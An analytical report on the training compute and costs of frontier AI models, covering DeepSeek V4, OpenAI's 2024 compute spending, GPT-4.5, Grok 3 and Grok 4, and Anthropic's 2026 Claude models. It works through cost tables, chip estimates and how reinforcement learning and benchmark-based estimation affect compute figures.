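| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $16 million |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the pretrained version of V4-Flash still beat the pretrained version of V3.2, a later member of the V3 family, on most benchmarks. V4-Pro took three times as much compute as V3 but a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

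The dollar figures cover only pretraining, and they are rough because V4 has a different attention method and DeepSeek may have used other chips. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. This process is much longer than V3's post-training, which took 5,000 GPU-hours.

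V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, has 552 billion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. DeepSeek's latest disclosure, published on 1 December, puts the hourly revenue from serving the model at 118 yuan per Huawei Ascend chip and 318 yuan per comparable NVIDIA chip. The technology blog 大G看科技 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, notes that the measurements lasted only two hours and that DeepSeek assumed the chips were 80% busy. These figures are revenue from customers, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of a training run.

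Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has published less about the compute for Kimi K3, its July 2026 model. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips, the pretraining GPU-hours or the number of training tokens, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Without the token count, the total compute is unknown, but each trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million of GPU time at V3's speed and price.

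## OpenAI in 2024: final runs and the whole compute bill

DeepSeek listed the costs that its $5.576 million figure excluded but did not estimate them. A rough estimate is possible for OpenAI because journalists saw documents showing the company's total compute spending for 2024. Epoch AI compared that total with its own estimates of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. The final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training.

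### What GPT-4 cost

GPT-4, from March 2023, already had several prices. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is the same behind all of them, but they include different things:

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and electricity | $40 million |
| Final run, at cloud prices | about $80 million |
| Final run and experiments, amortised hardware | $90 million |
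| Whole development, with staff and energy | $140 million to $190 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The $40 million, $90 million and $800 million come from Cottier and colleagues. The cloud figure of $80 million is double the first one because they found cloud prices about twice as high on average. It is plausible for GPT-4, since 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes 53 million GPU-hours on A100s at 35% utilisation, which works out to $1.50 an hour. The range for the whole development is $90 million divided by hardware's share of development costs, which was 47% to 64% for the four models they studied in detail.

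Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. His remark is too short to tell whether he meant the final run alone, which comes to $107 million at $2 per A100-hour, or the development cost.

### Where the staff share comes from

Cottier and colleagues based their hardware costs on 142 purchase and rental prices. If they knew only the price of a single GPU, they multiplied it by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server, then added the cost of the network. They calculated electricity costs by multiplying each chip's rated power by the share it typically draws, the data centre's overhead for cooling and power distribution, the chip-hours and the local electricity price.

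The estimates of staff costs are much rougher, because no developer publishes its payroll for a model. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed in each model's paper. They assumed that a contributor typically spent 20% of their working time on the model (range 5% to 80%) and cost the company $330,000 a year (range $210,000 to $690,000). At the middle values, GPT-4's 284 listed contributors amount to 57 full-time people and $19 million a year. The total staff cost is that annual figure multiplied by the length of the project in years.

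The resulting staff share of 29% to 49% hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The number of contributors grew from 25 to 284, but the hardware cost of development also rose, from $4 million to $90 million. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the pay figures come from Google engineers and an industry-wide survey, and nobody knows what OpenAI's shares were worth to its early employees.

 

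### Reconstructing the 2024 bill

Epoch AI took OpenAI's 2024 totals from reports in The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years", so only part of what it spent on research in 2024 appeared in that year's accounts. Epoch guessed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, and Epoch therefore doubled the figure to $2 billion. This brings the total for research and training to $5 billion. Epoch did not try to separate the two, because OpenAI has not explained how it distinguishes them.

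The two-year guess affects the final runs' share of the sum only modestly. With no spreading, the sum would be $4 billion, and final runs costing $480 million would be 12% of it. With spreading over three years, the sum would be $6 billion and their share would be 8%.

The totals are less certain. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They fit the company's other finances. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and made a large loss, and spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave it a believable margin of about 50%. The totals probably exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

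For the final runs, Epoch looked at models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. It gave most of them a range of operations. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, the ranges translate into these costs:

| Model | Epoch's range | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $14 million to $70 million |
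| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $1.4 million to $14 million |
| Sora Turbo | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $1.4 million to $140 million |
| Reasoning models (o1, o3 and others) | 1% to 30% of their base models | up to $25 million |
| Other updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o | up to $70 million |

The reasoning models may have cost more than this, since reinforcement learning uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining. But GPT-4.5 was almost certainly the largest item, and Epoch estimated its cost with a different method.

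### GPT-4.5: $130 million to $1.2 billion

Epoch had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster than about its operations. It used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate of the number of chips there. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Epoch's low and high values give

- 40,000 H100s × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.50 = $130 million
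- 100,000 H100s × 165 days × 24 hours × $3 = $1.19 billion

Each value is a 10th or 90th percentile, and all three inputs would have to be low or high together to reach these totals. If the inputs vary independently and each range is symmetric on a log scale, the middle estimate is about $390 million, with an 80% range of roughly $200 million to $750 million.

Estimates of the model's training compute disagree because OpenAI has not published its size or number of training tokens, both of which the 6ND rule requires. The hardware method requires the cluster, the dates and the utilisation. Epoch's low values give 86 million GPU-hours, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation. Its high values give 396 million GPU-hours, or 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation, nearly eight times as much compute. Training at 8 bits could raise the total further. Another method multiplies GPT-4's compute by an assumed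 growth factor, but the GPT-4 figure is itself speculative. Estimating the rental price avoids most of these problems because it depends only on GPU-hours.

### The other nine tenths

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs, or 9.6% of the $5 billion it spent on R&D compute. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, but how much went to each is unknown.

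A single experiment takes little compute compared with a final run. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B from test runs of at most 10^22 FLOP each, less than 1/3,000 of the compute used in the final run. But laboratories test many ideas and have to repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Some of these runs fail, and others produce a complete model that is not good enough to release.

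Generating data takes only forward passes, which use about two operations per parameter for each token. Generating a trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of the compute used to train Llama. Its share of the cost would be larger, because chips usually run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

OpenAI's research and training compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs, well above the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 from Cottier and colleagues. That multiplier covers work towards one model, while OpenAI's $5 billion also includes research for models that came out later, which adds a lot when a company's spending more than doubles each year. So not all of the $5 billion should be attributed to GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

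Final runs would also make up a larger share of operations than of dollars, because chips sit idle more during experiments, while engineers debug code or prepare the next run. If final runs reached 40% utilisation and everything else 20%, final runs would account for about 18% of the operations.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026:

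| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. One of them, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

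If most of the money goes into finding out what works, a company should be able to spend less on experiments by reading papers, studying a competitor's model or training on its output. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

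### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so their cloud bills are a fair measure of what they use:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion planned |
| Anthropic | $433 million | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $8.9 billion in the first half, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |

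The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion figure in testimony, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Josh You compares Anthropic's fourfold annual growth with about threefold growth at OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter spending, annualized, was almost $40 billion, including infrastructure as well as compute. Spending rose partly because Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025.

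OpenAI used its compute mostly for research and training in 2024, but the split between that work and inference was roughly even in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more on research and training ($4.1 billion) than on inference ($2.7 billion) in 2025. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion.

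Anthropic's business has grown enormously since then, but serving customers still takes the smaller part of its compute spending. In its stock-market filing, the company estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 went to serving Claude's users and most went to research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

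### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing capacity each of the largest developers was using at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 million to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 million to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 million to 1.72 million |
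| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 million to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 million to 0.70 million |

The estimate of OpenAI's chip count is among the best supported. The company disclosed the power of the data centres it used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converted these figures into chips using NVIDIA's sales in each period and the power each type of server draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. At 40% utilisation, 1.74 million H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in under nine hours.

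By the same method, OpenAI had an estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of 2024. Training GPT-4.5 would then have used between a fifth and half of them. A final run can use a large share of a company's chips and still be a small part of its annual compute bill, because it lasts only a few months.

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker, since it starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. This is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Possible explanations are that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and that the many Google and Amazon chips it uses are cheaper to rent. Amazon's data centres for Anthropic offer some support for the memo's figure. Epoch estimates that two of them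 held 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, not counting the NVIDIA chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are hard to separate from the rest of each company, which uses the same kinds of chips to select advertisements and rank posts. Even with these two included, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Anthropic's breakdown of its own compute

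On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its research compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI itself took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The two categories may overlap, and neither gives a separate figure for final training runs. The week may also have been unusual, for instance if a large run was under way.

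According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the 6% does not measure the overall safety effort. If research and development took two thirds of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter, 6% of that would still be about $400 million in three months, not far below Epoch's estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024.

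Anthropic published the figures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier development. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify, and therefore something such an agreement could possibly regulate. For example, developers could reserve a share of their compute for safety work or limit how much AI research agents can use. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so they can monitor these numbers themselves.

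## Grok 3 and Grok 4: the largest runs with public estimates

Grok 3 and Grok 4, language models from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, have the highest public estimates of training compute of any models. The estimates are about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, released in February 2025, and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released that July. Each is at least 12 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. xAI has not published either model's size or number of training tokens, so the estimates are based on what is known about its cluster and on public remarks by Musk and his colleagues.

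### Reconstructing Grok 3

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk announced at the start of September 2024 that its 100,000 H100s were online, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a set of notes on the launch, pretraining ended early in January 2025. That leaves about 120 days:

100,000 GPUs × 120 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP

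Epoch AI's figure in *Compute-intensive models* is 4.64 × 10^26. It combines the running time of the cluster with two statements by xAI, that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took around 15 times as much as Grok 2. Musk had earlier given a factor of 10 for pretraining, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. The different pieces of evidence give:

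| Evidence | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cluster at 40% utilisation until early January (120 days) | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| Cluster at 40% utilisation until the release (168 days) | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| 10 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 10 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The comparisons with Grok 2 provide little independent support for the Grok 3 estimate. Epoch AI derived Grok 2's compute partly from Grok 3's, so multiplying it by 15 largely reproduces the Grok 3 estimate. The comparison with GPT-4 is independent but imprecise, because Epoch's 90% range for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

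The cluster is therefore the best evidence. It would have had to average 45% utilisation to reach 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP by early January, or 32% if training continued until the release. Meta averaged about 35% for Llama on a sixth as many GPUs. Epoch calls its estimate "confident", which seems fair. Even if the estimate is three times too high, Grok 3 took four times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

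### What Grok 4 cost

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, a figure it scaled up from what is known about Grok 3. All its other estimates for the run follow from those hours:

| Resource | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $490 million | $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour |
| Electricity | 310 gigawatt-hours | 700 watts per GPU, times 2.03 for other hardware and 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, at three quarters of peak draw |
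| Water | about 750 million litres | 158 gallons per megawatt-hour for gas-fired power, plus 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour in the data centre |
| CO2 | about 150,000 tons | 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, since gas turbines powered the site |

Epoch also estimated what the run would cost if the developer owned the chips, by adding electricity to the hardware's depreciation, and again got $490 million. Owning chips usually costs about half as much as renting them in the cloud, but $2 an hour is a low rent for an H100. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the capital cost of the site at $12.9 billion for the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, or $47,000 each. Under Cottier and colleagues' formula, 246 million chip-hours would account for about $420 million of that cost, before electricity.

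Epoch's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 looks too low. Performing 5 × 10^26 operations in that time requires 57% utilisation at 16 bits, well above PaLM's 46% or Llama's best of 43%. Colossus could also have supplied 288 million hours during Grok 3's 120 days of pretraining, more than Epoch estimates for Grok 4, the larger run. At 40% utilisation, Grok 4 would have taken 351 million hours, cost $700 million and used 440 gigawatt-hours. Training partly with 8-bit numbers would explain the difference, but xAI has not disclosed the precision. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that Epoch's own estimates of the operations and hours are very uncertain.

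### How reinforcement learning spends compute

Grok 3 was mainly an advance in pretraining. For Grok 4, xAI focused on reinforcement learning, which it ran on 200,000 GPUs "at pretraining scale", according to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025). This stage had been small in earlier models. For DeepSeek-V3, for example, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.664 million for pretraining.

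xAI has not published its algorithm, but a common version works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, one token at a time.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running the code that the model wrote. If there is no simple check, a second model, called a reward model, gives the score.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
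4. The updated model makes new attempts.

In pretraining the text already exists, so the model needs only a forward and a backward pass, which the 6ND rule counts. In reinforcement learning the model must first generate the text, which takes another 2 × N operations per token. If every attempt is used in the update, the total is 8 × N per token, so 6ND undercounts the total by a quarter.

6ND often leaves out more than this. When all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, none is better than the average and the model can't learn from them, so a developer may discard them. If only one attempt in four goes into the update, each token used for training requires 4 × 2N + 6N = 14N operations, and 6ND counts less than half of them. A reward model adds about two operations per token for each of its own parameters. It also has to be trained, which Epoch AI points out can involve generating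 millions of responses.

GPU-hours rise even faster than operations, because a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token and does little arithmetic with each parameter. xAI also trained Grok 4 to use a code interpreter and search the web, and waiting for those tools can leave GPUs idle. Outsiders who know the number of GPUs and the length of the run must therefore guess the utilisation with less evidence than they have for pretraining. A month on 200,000 H100s provides 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and half as much at 20%.

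Epoch AI's figures include pretraining and later training but not the generation of synthetic data. Its estimates for reinforcement learning can be far off. In the same article, Epoch estimated that DeepSeek's R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining, but the GPU-hours DeepSeek has disclosed for R1-Zero are less than 4% of those for V3's pretraining.

### Ten times the compute of what?

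xAI wrote that Grok 4's training run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the claim more exactly: Grok 4 used 10 times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. Musk went further at the launch and said that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", as quoted by R&D World. He got there by counting one tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

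If the second increase applied only to reinforcement learning, the two increases cannot be multiplied to give a total. The hardware was also insufficient for a hundredfold increase over Grok 2, which would be 3 × 10^27 FLOP by Epoch's estimate. Between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4, 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could have done just under 10^27 FLOP, and adding all of Grok 3's training brings the total to about 1.4 × 10^27.

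Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 is harder to judge, because it depends on how much compute Grok 3's reinforcement learning used. The following totals assume that Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3. If Grok 3's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, a tenfold increase for Grok 4 would bring that to 10%, for a total of about 5.1 × 10^26. If it used 10%, Grok 4's reinforcement learning would equal its pretraining, as xAI's phrase "at pretraining scale" suggests, and the total would be 9.3 × 10^26. There isn't enough public information to tell which total is closer.

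Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions claims that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP but calls them dubious. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027.

### What the scale bought

At its release, Grok 4 led several benchmarks. xAI reported that it scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, nearly double the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that works on several solutions in parallel, scored 50.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Heavy's score comes partly from the extra compute it uses for each answer, which is separate from its training compute.

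Transformer concluded that Grok 4 was still not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", suggesting that it made up for weaker algorithms by spending more money.

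That may be right, but the comparison cannot show it, because xAI changed several things at once. Besides using more compute, xAI says it made training six times as compute-efficient and extended the training problems from mainly mathematics and code to many other fields. Its rivals used different data and methods, and GPT-5 came out a month later. To isolate the effect of scale, someone would have to train the same model by the same method with different amounts of compute. The closest public evidence is xAI's own chart of Grok 4's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which rose smoothly as reinforcement learning went on. This suggests that the extra compute helped xAI's model, but it doesn't show whether another laboratory could have reached the same scores with less.

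Epoch AI offers better evidence that compute spent on reasoning goes further than the same amount spent on pretraining. It compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Part of that gain comes from letting o1 reason for longer before it answers.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5

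OpenAI used the same discovery to make a final training run smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on little data and varies by benchmark.

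OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have required more experiments, more problems to train on and more time than OpenAI had while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Chips were also scarce. Epoch's Josh You told the publication Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months.

The ranking is plausible but inferred, because OpenAI hasn't published the compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Even Epoch AI's own figures for GPT-4.5 disagree. Epoch lists the model at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $90 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, but in its article on GPT-5 it expects a cost only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. The ranking also covers only final training runs. Epoch believes that developing GPT-5 took more compute overall, since OpenAI's spending on research and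 training compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Colossus 2 and the wait for Grok 5

Anthropic now rents the whole cluster that trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, under an agreement from May 2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into chip mismatches between the cluster and its other data centres, and delays in connecting them. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, so 12 days' rent is about what Epoch estimates it cost to train Grok 4.

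SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, Colossus 2, is now the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI puts it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, up from about 278,000 in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* bases such estimates on satellite images, the cooling equipment they show and SpaceX's stock-market filing, and projects 1.8 million for early 2027. For 90 days at 40% utilisation, the whole site could supply

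1.475 million × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 7.776 million seconds × 0.4 = 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is nine times the estimate for Grok 4, which the site could match in about ten days. The figure is only the site's capacity, and nobody has reported a run of that size. SpaceX also shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor, and uses its own part for several models at once.

Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). It was due in the first quarter of 2026. In April, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5.

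The models xAI has finished or nearly finished this year are smaller. Grok V9-Medium completed training by June with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then in use, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). It did not enter reinforcement learning until November. Musk blamed part of the delay on a rewrite of xAI's software in C and C++, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). That month he conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5 but said that Grok 5 might overtake it in two or three months.

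A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. If a 6-trillion-parameter model were as sparse as DeepSeek-V3 and trained on 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, far less than Grok 3's. A dense model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter would take 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly all the compute Colossus 2 could supply in 90 days. xAI has published neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens.

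Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, in a summary it has not updated with the latest figures for Colossus 2. Larger runs may well have taken place since July 2025, because several companies now have the chips for them, but no run has a higher public estimate.

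## The Claude models of 2026: frontier results below 10^26 operations

Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed the Claude figure on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and added that public estimates had typically been too high.

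Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked on that study, added that many of the models took considerably less. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning. At 40% utilisation and the October 2026 rental rate, 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million. That is about 2% of the nearly $10 billion that You reports Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

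The claim covers only "most" of the models, and Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic gave no figure for any single model, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular Claude model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP or a fifth of that. In 2025 the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement posted by Willison (2025).

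Other developers seem to have used more compute. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is now about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, according to Our World in Data. That is nearly double the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google account for the seven highest figures. The database has no estimate for roughly half of its notable models, including many of the latest frontier models.

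### Reading compute off benchmark scores

Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes or training token counts, so outsiders cannot use the 6ND rule. Instead, they mainly estimate compute from a curve fitted to other models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a separate S-shaped curve for each test, such as MMLU or GPQA, and takes the median of the resulting estimates. Each curve is flat at the bottom, where small models do little better than guessing, and near the maximum score.

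The flat top causes trouble with strong models. If s is the score as a share of the maximum, a simple curve of this kind gives

log C = m + (1/k) × ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

where m and k describe the test. Raising the score from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the last logarithm, while raising it from 95% to 97% adds 0.53. Two points near the top therefore move the estimate of log C almost seven times as far as two points in the middle.

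Epoch AI checked the method by withholding models with known compute and estimating them from the rest:

| Withheld | Model estimated | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| One model | Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| One model | Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| One model | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
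| All Llama 3 models | Smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| All Llama 3 models | Middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| All Llama 3 models | Largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates are too high. Seven is a small sample, but we have good reason to expect overestimates for new models. The curve shows how much compute older models needed for a given score. If developers have since found better training methods, a new model needs less compute to reach the same score, so the curve's estimate is too high.

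Suppose that a 2026 model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that an analyst estimates its compute from a curve based on 2024 models. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the estimate will be nine times too high, or 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At a factor of six each year, it will be 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI knew about this bias and fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which removes part of it. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores because the model was too recent. It also left out reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they run on each answer.

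The method did reasonably well for older Claude models. It estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. Dario Amodei has said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Epoch AI's best-known high estimate for Anthropic, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, came from comparisons with other models rather than from benchmark scores. Epoch reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Opus 4 was larger, and that it might match the scale of GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Kaplan's statement does not directly refute this estimate, because it is about models from 2026 and Opus 4 came out in May 2025. An earlier model could have needed more compute than its better successors.

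### One analyst's revision

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, had estimated the Opus 4 series partly from its price. The number of active parameters largely determines what it costs to process a token, so a guess about Anthropic's profit margin and the efficiency of its chips leads to a guess about the size of the model. Nesov arrived at about 650 billion active parameters and assumed 120 training tokens for each:

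6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov revised this in a reply to backslashN. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

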